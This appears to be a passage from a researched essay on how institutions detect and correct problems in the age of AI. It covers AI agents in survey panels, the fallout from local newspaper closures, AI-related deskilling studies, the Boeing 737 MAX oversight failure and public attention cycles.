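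Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood conflates three things: people who use AI to help them answer, people who hand a survey link to an agent, and agents that join a survey panel and take part with no human involved. They accept that Westwood demonstrated the second. The third is much harder, because an agent would have to build a believable account history and get past checks on its device and behavior. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, a company that sells access to online respondents, and another used to advise it.

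Their distinction matters for how many fake responses one operator could produce, but it is less reassuring about ordinary panel members. Someone with a real account and a long history could let an agent do the paid work. Identity checks would catch little of this, though checks on behavior might work.

It is not known how often autonomous AI agents answer surveys. Westwood and Samuel Frederick reported a rate of suspected AI use in early 2026, but Rothschild and colleagues argue that it is probably too high, since there is no sign that the pair first applied the usual methods for preventing and detecting AI assistance. Neither group has measured how many autonomous agents take part in real panels. The effect on survey results would depend on how far the agents' answers differ from people's. If agents supplied 5% of responses and 80% of those responses favored a policy that half of real people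 favored, the survey would overstate support by 1.5 points.

Official household surveys are less exposed. The agency chooses the addresses, so an agent can't enroll itself, and an interviewer usually speaks to someone in the household. BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer online from 2027 to raise response and cut costs. People in the sample could then delegate their answers to an agent.

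### Substitutes for asking people

Governments already hold records that nobody has to volunteer, such as tax and benefit files. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) reports a British experiment that linked Labour Force Survey answers to payroll tax records and reweighted them to match. This raised the estimated employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points and made almost no difference in 2025. If the adjusted figure is right, the survey was less than a point off in early 2024 even with five in six households missing, which implies that nonrespondents' employment rate was only about one point higher than respondents', after the usual weighting. But the survey had made the rise in the number of people outside the workforce look worse than it probably was.

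The error also changed direction. ONS found that employees were apparently underrepresented in 2019, overrepresented at the height of the pandemic, and then underrepresented again, so a fixed correction would have failed. ONS could see these changes only because it had an independent record to compare against, and it still treats the method as a proof of concept.

Tax records show who has a job, but not who is looking for one, and the reweighting had much less effect on unemployment. Benefit claims are a poor replacement because, as ONS notes, many unemployed people can't or don't claim, while some claimants have jobs. In summer 2024, a rule change added about 120,000 people to the claimant count without anyone losing work. Such records measure people's dealings with the state, so a government can change the figures by changing its rules. They also can't show what people want or whether they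 feel they have a say, which any measure of lost influence would probably need.

AI could make surveys cheaper by conducting interviews or sorting written answers. It could also predict what nonrespondents would have said, but this is risky if the model learns only from respondents. In the earlier example, unemployment was 4% among respondents and 6% among nonrespondents, with a response rate of 64%. Such a model would tend to predict 4% for everyone, so by the bias formula the survey's estimate would still be 0.72 points too low. If statisticians counted the predictions as answers, the margin of error would shrink and the wrong figure would look more certain. To correct the bias, the model would need information about nonrespondents, either from linked records or from interviewers who went back and persuaded some of them to talk.

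## Local journalism and the monitoring of government

Monitoring a government means looking for faults that the people responsible would rather hide. It often turns up facts that are missing from official statistics because no official body has an interest in recording them. In the United States, local newspapers have traditionally done much of this work.

Bell, a poor suburb of Los Angeles with about 37,000 residents, lost its newspaper in the late 1990s. As Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) recount in *Financing dies in darkness*, residents wondered for years how their officials could afford to live so well. The town manager, Robert Rizzo, owned a beachfront mansion and a horse ranch. Residents tried to interest the media, but the nearest television stations rarely covered Bell and the big Los Angeles papers were short of staff. In July 2010, Los Angeles Times reporters found that Rizzo earned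 $787,637 a year, up from $72,000 in 1993. Two months later, the district attorney charged eight officials with stealing $5.5 million. People at city hall must have known what Rizzo earned, but they had no reason to publish it.

### How fewer reporters could lead to worse conduct

When a newspaper stops sending a reporter to city hall, fewer people read the contracts and audits, and fewer problems become public. Officials then face a smaller expected penalty, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by what they would lose if exposed. Suppose an official could gain $50,000 by steering a contract to a friend and would lose $500,000 if the public found out. The official comes out ahead on average only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. If cuts at the newspaper lower that chance from 15% to 5%, then even with no change in the law, the official has a reason to go ahead.

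Weaker coverage also gives honest officials less reason to work hard, because voters are less likely to hear about their good work. Gao and colleagues draw on a model by the economists Andrea Prat and David Strömberg, in which a politician divides a budget between public services and private gain. The more voters are informed, the more the politician spends on services.

Residents who can spot a pothole themselves still need a newspaper to find out about an inflated contract. They also can't easily tell an honest local government from one that nobody is checking, since neither produces any scandals. Coverage can shrink before a newspaper closes. Gao and colleagues counted articles about local government budgets in papers that later shut down. The average paper ran about 150 a year until two years before closing, 130 the year before and 80 in the closing year, although part of the last drop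 may reflect a shortened year. Football coverage fell in proportion, so these papers were shrinking overall.

### Newspaper closures and the cost of borrowing

Cities and counties borrow by selling bonds, and lenders demand more interest from governments they consider risky. Gao and colleagues compared bonds issued between 1999 and 2015 in 204 counties that lost a daily newspaper with bonds from 1,062 counties that didn't. Losses included mergers and cuts to fewer than four days of publication a week. Starting three years after a loss, new bonds carried 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) more interest than they otherwise would have. The increase was 10.6 basis points for revenue bonds, which a government repays from the income of a particular project.

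Gao and colleagues put the extra cost at $650,000 per bond issue, but this assumes ten basis points on $65 million over ten years. At 5.5 basis points, the cost is about $360,000. *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, from the advocacy group Rebuild Local News, applies a premium of 8.6 basis points to the share of each state's population without local news. This extends a result about newspaper closures to places that may never have had a daily newspaper.

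A town whose main factory shuts may lose both its newspaper and its good credit, without one loss causing the other. Gao and colleagues therefore made three further comparisons:

| Comparison | Why a weak economy is an unlikely explanation | Extra interest after a closure |
|---|---|---|
| The closure county and a neighbor of similar population that had its own newspaper | A regional slump should affect both | 7.3 basis points more than in the neighbor |
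| Counties with few newspapers and counties with many | A slump should raise costs in both, but only the first group loses most of its coverage | 10.3 points with few newspapers, no significant change with many |
| Closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements | Craigslist took advertising from newspapers in strong and weak economies alike | 4 to 6 points |

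Together, these tests make a good case that newspaper closures raised borrowing costs. The comparison with neighbors can't rule out a shock that hit only one county, but such a shock should also have raised costs in counties with many newspapers. The Craigslist test is valid only if the site affected bonds solely by closing newspapers. Craigslist also took income from papers that survived, so the test may overstate the effect of closures. Gao and colleagues also argue that closures were spread across good and bad years, but by their figures, about 14 newspapers closed a year during recessions and 10 a year otherwise.

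The reason for lenders' reaction is less clear. Some evidence suggests that governments became less efficient. After a newspaper closed, counties employed about four more public workers per 1,000 residents, and their deficits grew by about $53 per resident. But the extra workers might have provided services that residents wanted. The prices at which traders bought and sold the same bond also varied about 5% more, which suggests that lenders were instead reacting to having less information.

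The effect was 12.3 basis points in states whose capital is far from their economic center, compared with 5.5 in other states. Earlier research links isolated capitals to worse government. Losing a newspaper therefore seems to do the most harm where government already works badly, which would have to be true for decline to reinforce itself.

### Companies behave worse too

*When the local newspaper leaves town*, by Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, examines 33 closures of daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, excluding mergers and reduced schedules. The sample covered 10,647 factories, stores and other sites belonging to listed companies, each with at least one federal violation on record between 2000 and 2017. In the three years after a closure, violations at nearby sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with sites in the same state whose local newspapers stayed open.

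Heese and colleagues controlled for local unemployment and each site's sales and staff. More persuasively, they found the increase mainly at companies that were large or had received a lot of local coverage. Less visible companies in the same counties faced the same economy, but their conduct changed much less. The increase was also concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper.

The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages. At least 84% of sites had no violation in a given year, so Heese and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the penalty. With so many zeros, the estimated percentage increase depends partly on whether penalties are measured in dollars or in thousands of dollars. Heese and colleagues also found an increase using a method that avoids this problem, but they don't report its size. They could count only violations that regulators detected,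 so if newspapers had been helping regulators find them, the true increase was larger. But companies may have moved some misconduct from places with newspapers to places without, in which case the national total rose less than the local figures suggest.

Newspapers are not always willing to criticize local companies. Other researchers found that newspapers slanted coverage in favor of local firms that advertised, and that the press near a DuPont plant played down its chemical pollution. Studies of the press in general also disagree about whether coverage changes what companies do. Heese and colleagues cite research that found Russian companies improved their governance after critical coverage in British and American newspapers, and other research that found press coverage had no effect on executives' pay.

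### Members of Congress and local elections

*Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (James Snyder and David Strömberg, 2010) examines newspaper coverage of members of the US House of Representatives. A newspaper covers a representative more when most of its readers live in that representative's district. Coverage is therefore thin where newspaper markets and district boundaries match poorly, for reasons that have little to do with the local economy. Voters in these districts knew less about their representatives, who testified at fewer hearings and voted with their party more often. The districts also received less federal money. The study compared more coverage with less, so it can't show what happens when a newspaper disappears.

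The Cincinnati Post closed in 2007, when a 30-year operating agreement with its rival, The Cincinnati Enquirer, ended. The papers had made the agreement in 1977, so the timing depended less on the local economy than is usual for closures, although the Post was also losing readers. According to Gao and colleagues, a 2009 study by Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido found that turnout and campaign spending then fell in the places that had relied on the Post most. Local elections became less competitive, and incumbents were more likely to stay in office. One closure may not be typical, but the finding matters for correcting course because elections are how residents remove officials who perform badly.

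### How much local news has disappeared

The Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism tracks local news outlets across the United States. Its *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that around 5,400 newspapers remain, 40% fewer than in 2004. Another 170 closed between July 2025 and August 2026. The Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) defines "news deserts" as counties without any professional, locally based news. The number of news deserts rose by 26 to 238, about one county in 13. This was the largest rise in at least five years.

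Counting newspapers understates the loss, because the surviving papers employ fewer people. *Confronting the Future of Local News* cites Medill's estimate that newspaper newsrooms had 75,000 journalists in 2005 and just under 30,000 in 2023. Dividing those figures by the same source's counts of newspapers gives an average newsroom of about 8.5 journalists in 2005 and 5.4 in 2023. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. The decline looks steeper relative to population. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) puts it at 81%, from about 40 local journalists per 100,000 people in 2002 to 7.8 now.

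Most of this happened before modern AI, as advertising moved online. Recent closures also have ordinary causes. Newsprint prices rose nearly 18% in a year, fewer than one in five Americans pay for news, and some owners retired without finding a buyer.

### AI summaries and lost readers

AI may now be drawing readers away from newspapers as well. When a search engine or chatbot answers a question directly, the reader has less reason to visit the newspaper that did the reporting, and the newspaper loses a chance to show an advertisement or sell a subscription. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google visits that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't, and they clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because Google tends to show summaries for questions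 that a short answer can settle.

Traffic to 100 of the largest newspapers fell by more than 45% in four years, according to *From the Northwestern Medill Local News Initiative*, a summary of the 2025 findings. Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reports a 50% drop for local newspapers. The four-year period began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and before Google introduced its AI summaries, so AI is unlikely to explain all of the decline.

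At McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, the fall was much faster. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that the company's unique visitors fell by 39% and its paid digital subscriptions by 17% in a year. McClatchy laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026, although a person close to the decision told The New York Times that the cuts weren't about AI. The company has heavy debts, and its hedge fund owner had been cutting costs for years.

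In November, McClatchy's executives told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business and that AI agents would take over much of the company's work. They also presented new websites about crime, college sports, camping and the coastal South, with some AI-generated articles. One executive described the plan as a way to "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat," though AI could free money for reporting.

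An AI can summarize a town's affairs only if someone has reported them. If the readers who paid for that reporting switch to AI summaries, there will be less reporting to summarize. People might not notice, because the AI would still answer their questions.

### Startups and public money

Medill counted about 300 new outlets in five years, including 75 in the latest year, but concluded that they haven't made up for the losses from closures (Fortune, 2025). Most of the new outlets are in metropolitan areas, while many closures leave rural counties with no local outlet. The new Southern Illinois Source will use students and freelancers to cover some of those counties, starting with a $100,000 grant.

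Public money has also helped. According to Rebuild Local News, which lobbied for this funding, six states provided more than $129 million between 2020 and 2025. An Illinois tax credit of just over $4 million supported more than 260 journalism jobs, or about $15,000 per job, though some of those jobs would probably have existed anyway. Illinois then lost 30 newspapers between July 2025 and August 2026, more than any other state. Britain's statistics office could repair its failing survey because it was clearly responsible for the survey, but no single body is responsible for restoring a town's newspaper. A local government that benefits from the lack of scrutiny also has little reason to help.

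### Could AI do the monitoring?

AI can already transcribe a council meeting, compare this year's budget with last year's and flag a contract that skipped competitive bidding. Denver's Rocky Mountain News, which closed in 2009, had reported that 390 special taxing districts around the city lacked oversight. A few reporters could never follow all of these districts, but AI could read every document the districts publish. It could also cover some of the 1,863 US counties that had no daily newspaper at any time between 1996 and 2015.

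Other stories would have been harder for an AI tool to find. The Rocky Mountain News uncovered a handshake deal between the city and the airline Lufthansa, and a scheme that paid airport employees wages they hadn't earned. The Cincinnati Post revealed that a city manager had altered internal audits. A tool that read only official records would probably have missed the deal and the scheme, and it would have summarized the altered versions of the audits. AI agents can also file records requests and write to potential sources, but a clerk who risks being fired may be less willing to confide in an agent than in a reporter.

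In an early attempt to fill news deserts with AI, the company Nota ran local news sites, but it shut them down in 2026 after Axios and the journalism institute Poynter found dozens of plagiarized quotes, phrases and photos. One company's failure is weak evidence about what better tools could do, but AI sites can copy local reporting only where journalists are still producing it.

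## Expertise inside institutions

A survey or a newspaper report can show that something has changed, but working out what the change means takes expertise. Part of that expertise is explicit knowledge, which people can write down in a manual or a formula. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully put into words, such as an experienced doctor's sense that a patch of tissue looks wrong.

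Institutions renew their expertise through a training path. Beginners study, do simple work under supervision, make mistakes and take on harder cases until they can supervise others. If the path breaks, the manuals remain, but the tacit knowledge is lost when the people who hold it retire. The institution can look unchanged from outside, with the same job titles and reports. The loss shows only when staff have to work without their usual tools or have to find an error in someone else's work.

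AI could weaken expertise in three ways:

- People lose skills they no longer use.
- Institutions train too few beginners to replace the experts who leave.
- Overseers come to depend on the people they oversee for the knowledge they need to check them.

Expertise can also disappear much faster for unrelated reasons, such as the recent staff cuts at US statistical agencies.

### Skills that fade with disuse

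The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced such software. They compared only examinations done without it, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way.

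Unlike most work on the subject, this study measured performance. But it compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. Once doctors could choose when to use the software, they may also have used it for different patients than they examined without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

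A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

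| Group | Doctors | Detection without AI, before using it | Detection without AI, after using it | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 19 | 28.4% | 22.4% | Yes |
| Norway, experienced | 6 | 28.3% | 27.2% | No |
| Norway, inexperienced | 7 | 31.9% | 36.3% | No |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to in the table. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. The software also didn't raise these doctors' detection rate while they were using it, so they may have relied on it less than the Polish doctors did.

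AI raised inexperienced doctors' detection rate to 39.5% while it was on. Their rate was 36.3% afterward, but the apparent improvement over their starting rate disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start each performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The inexperienced doctors had also gained an average of 17 months of experience between the first phase and the last. Nobody knows whether they would have improved more without AI, because the trial had no group that trained without it. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better work on their own.

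Sahoo's model uses an assumed decay rate of 9% a year for unused capacity. The colonoscopy studies come much closer to measuring skill decay, but they don't establish whether any occurs over a few months.

### Learning with AI help

A beginner who uses AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers learning Trio, a software library new to them. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could ask a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

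The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz. The group without AI scored 15 to 17 points higher, depending on which published figure one uses, and took about as long on the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check what an AI has written. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

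What programmers asked the chatbot seemed to matter a great deal. Four had it write all their code, and they averaged 19.5 minutes and a score of 39%. Seven asked only about concepts, and they averaged 22 minutes and a score of 65%. But the programmers chose their own approaches, so those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway.

The experiment measured learning over about an hour, so it can't show what happens to a programmer over years. Its chatbot also ran on an older model, GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents, which need less thought from the user. They did the research in a program run by Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude.

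In the first of their early trials, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. An employer who wants beginners to practice without AI may have trouble enforcing a ban on it.

Other experiments have found conflicting effects of AI use on people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a supervised trial with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished answers.

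AI often helps beginners the most while they have access to it. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which call center workers resolved 15% more issues with an AI assistant, and less experienced workers gained more than average. Such gains can let an institution do more with the staff it has, but they don't show that the staff have learned anything. In a study of consultants doing data science, the consultants lost the extra ability once they no longer had access to AI.

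### Skills that people can afford to lose

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge* that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgment. In their example, sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS haven't lost any power over their lives.

Correcting mistakes also depends on whether people can notice them. A crew that trusts a faulty GPS may notice that the coastline looks wrong, but a doctor who relies on software and misses an adenoma may never find out. A society can more safely give up a skill if errors are easy to see, or if someone else can still check the result independently.

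Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used an automated tool to rate whether each conversation could lead a user to believe something false, leave a moral judgment to Claude or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages, often more than 50 times in a conversation, and apparently sent them as written. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted.

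Most of this is evidence of potential harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. They also didn't test anyone's skills, so the study only suggests that people might lose them. Most relevant to correction, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than usual. If people like the exchanges that weaken their judgment, companies that rely on their ratings will get little warning of the harm.

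### Fewer beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

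One possible explanation is that AI replaces the explicit knowledge that new graduates learn in their courses, while making tacit knowledge more valuable. But senior workers gained their tacit knowledge by doing junior work. A company that saves money by hiring fewer beginners can hope to recruit experts other companies have trained, but this stops working if every company does the same.

The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose an agency hires ten people a year, who spend ten years as juniors and 30 as seniors, so it has 100 juniors and 300 seniors. In Deutsch's terms, training adds ten years of lag. If the agency cuts hiring to five a year, the number of seniors stays at 300 for ten years and then falls by five a year. Even if the agency restores hiring as soon as the fall begins, the number keeps dropping for another ten years, to 250, and returns to 300 only 50 years after the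 original cut. The agency could recover faster by hiring extra juniors or finding experts elsewhere, but it would have to notice the problem before the number of seniors changed.

The payroll study measures employment, not skill, so it gives no direct evidence about expertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also stress that it doesn't establish that AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the original findings, but the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, which counts against that explanation. However, the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Young people who can't find work in one occupation may also build expertise in another.

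### Boeing and the loss of independent checking

An institution can keep its authority to check others' work and still lack the knowledge to do it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe. Good Morning America explains that the FAA lets manufacturers do part of this work under a program that Congress mandated. Boeing's own employees performed these duties for the FAA.

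In March 2017, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a flight to Jakarta in October 2018 on which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. An extra pilot riding in the cockpit recognized what was happening, and the plane reached Jakarta. The next day, the same plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157.

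The Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, found that the agency and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA engineers struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing Boeing, and the program that let Boeing employees act for the FAA didn't ensure that they were independent enough.

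This case, which did not involve modern AI, is a good example of an overseer that lacked the knowledge to check the work it oversaw. It is weaker evidence that delegation had destroyed knowledge the FAA once had, since neither investigation measured the agency's expertise over time. Other failures contributed. In the House report, the committee's Democratic staff accuse Boeing of concealing information and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight." According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, so it still had people who could see problems.

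Correction came only after 346 deaths. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and two remain open. One of those two is that the FAA update its rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models, the weakness that MCAS exposed. A later audit of Boeing's production still found failures in FAA oversight, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, a statement from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

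Governments that want to check AI developers face a similar problem, because the companies that build the newest models hold much of the knowledge about them. But here public expertise is growing, from a low base. Britain set up a government institute to test advanced AI models in 2023, and independent groups test them as well. The Boeing case suggests that such evaluators need access to the developer's own safety tests as well as skilled staff, and that their findings have to count when managers want to go ahead.

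### Does AI destroy institutions?

Law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI will ruin universities, courts, the press and other civic institutions even when people use it as intended. They believe it does so by eroding expertise, cutting short the arguments through which institutions reach decisions, and isolating people from one another.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that when AI seems good enough to replace human judgment, financial pressure leads institutions to replace people with it. Employees normally adapt what they know to new circumstances and pass it on to whoever takes over their job. This stops when an AI takes over, and the people it displaces lose practice. The institution becomes worse at adapting because it is left with a system that, according to Hartzog and Silbey, can only look backward.

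The law school dean Andrew Perlman replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, according to the law professor Paul Horwitz's account in Jotwell. Many people who need a lawyer can't get one, so for them the alternative to imperfect AI advice is no advice. Perlman disclosed that Claude had helped a great deal in drafting the reply. His school promotes AI enthusiastically, though this doesn't make the objection wrong.

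Horwitz is more sympathetic to Hartzog and Silbey but notes that trust in institutions and commitment to their rules declined long before AI. He compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already burning. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who admired the paper, wrote in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that the paper's criticism applies to current generative AI, not to every possible kind.

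The experiments on learning also count against the claim that the damage is inevitable, since people who asked AI for explanations often learned well. Hartzog and Silbey would reply that few people resist shortcuts for long. This has some support, since some programmers used AI after they were told not to. Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI can only look backward is harder to defend now that AI systems solve open research problems in mathematics.

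Their own paper contains a counterexample. Commercial legal database companies once offered discounts to law schools that agreed to train students to use their products. Law schools responded by building their own free public databases and helping others do the same.

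## Public attention to slow-moving problems

Experts can understand a problem for years while nobody does much about it. A society knows about a problem once the facts reach people who could act on them, but it attends to the problem only when people spend scarce time, money or votes on it. For example, someone who tells a pollster that flood defenses matter knows about the problem, but isn't attending to it until they do something like choose a candidate based on that issue.

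Governments also have limited attention. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, draw on the social scientist Herbert Simon, who described people as "serial information processors" because they can attend to only a small part of the world at a time. A legislature can hold only so many hearings, so new issues push out old ones. Problems that grow over decades are easy to push out, and Sahoo's model treats this neglect as a cause of disempowerment.

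### The issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American interest in most domestic problems rises and falls in five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events alert the public, which also becomes confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
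3. **Realizing the cost.** People learn that a solution would require sacrifices. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to keep driving.
4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others get bored. By then, another problem is usually entering its second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** Interest returns only now and then.

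Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems with three features. Only a minority suffers directly, usually less than 15% of the population. The arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem isn't exciting, or no longer is.

A gradual loss of influence to AI would fit this description well at first. It might hurt only a minority early on, such as young workers in exposed occupations, while many more people benefit from using AI. No single day would make a dramatic news story. But if most people came to suffer from the loss, Downs's theory would no longer give a strong reason to expect their interest to fade.

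### What a burst of attention leaves behind

Baumgartner and Jones focus more on what governments build while attention lasts. In their account, policy on most subjects stays stable for long periods. A small circle of officials, companies and experts runs it, and balancing feedback keeps changes small. Occasionally, reinforcing feedback takes over. Legislators have little reason to work on a bill that can't pass, but a school shooting or a prominent study can persuade them that others will now join in. As more legislators join, the bill looks more likely to pass, which attracts still more of them, even if nobody has changed their mind about how serious the problem is. Political scientists call this pattern of long stability and sudden change punctuated equilibrium.

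A burst of public attention soon ends, but the agencies and rules created during it usually remain. Downs also thought so, and gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government had set up to fight poverty. Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, but the office's preschool program, Head Start, continued after both were gone.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for this pattern in the 2,071 times the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization between 1933 and mid-1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Peters and Hogwood report that in five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

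Their counts give only mixed support for that result. The first "decade" in the data covers less than seven years and the last covers twelve and a half, so the counts need to be compared per year. On that basis, activity was higher after the peak than before it in defense, international affairs and welfare. It was lower in transportation, which is one of their five areas, and in housing, which they left out. Education, the remaining area, peaked in the last period, so there is no later activity to compare. There is clearer evidence that governments keep reworking what they have built. In commerce, replacements of existing organizations rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

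Lasting institutions can still miss much of a problem. Baumgartner and Jones point out that governments usually assign a new agency one part of a complicated problem. The agency then keeps working on that part, and the rest may have to wait for another burst of attention.

### Voters and prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined whether voters reward politicians for preventing harm. They compared county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They followed the same counties over time and controlled for national trends and the damage each county had suffered.

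When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per resident, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. The $7 estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error running from about $1.60 to $13, but preparedness probably paid for itself.

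Healy and Malhotra found little support for the idea that voters neglect disaster preparedness because they are short-sighted. Voters didn't reward preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. They also didn't reward relief spending on shared needs, such as clearing debris. Only direct payments to individuals won votes. Voters may therefore neglect prevention because its benefits are shared, and not only because they come late. People's influence over their institutions is also a shared benefit, so politicians who protect it might gain few votes.

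The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, but that voters value preparedness more than legislators realize. This is compatible with the election results if people favor prevention when asked about it but vote on other issues.

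### Shifting baselines

People can fail to notice a slow change because their idea of normal changes with it. Researchers call this a shifting baseline. Someone who grew up beside a lake with few fish may consider that normal, although their grandparents would have been shocked. This may help explain why some past societies didn't respond to slow threats.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people stop remarking on unusual weather. They took 2.18 billion Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016, identified those about the weather, and matched them with weekly temperatures in each US county. People posted more when the weather was unusual for the place and season. But unusual cold no longer drew extra comment once a county had experienced the same cold for more than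 five years in a row. Unusual heat seemed to become unremarkable even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. People apparently compared the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

Moore and colleagues tested whether people had adapted to the unusual temperatures by measuring the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. The temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, so people had stopped remarking on the weather even though it continued to bother them.

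A baseline that moves like this can hide a trend of any size. Suppose temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year, and people compare each year with the one five years earlier. Every year will seem 0.25°C warmer than normal, even after 80 years, when the total rise is 4°C. They would notice the rate of warming but not the total. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to a high-emissions scenario and found that about a quarter of the years this century would seem cooler than normal.

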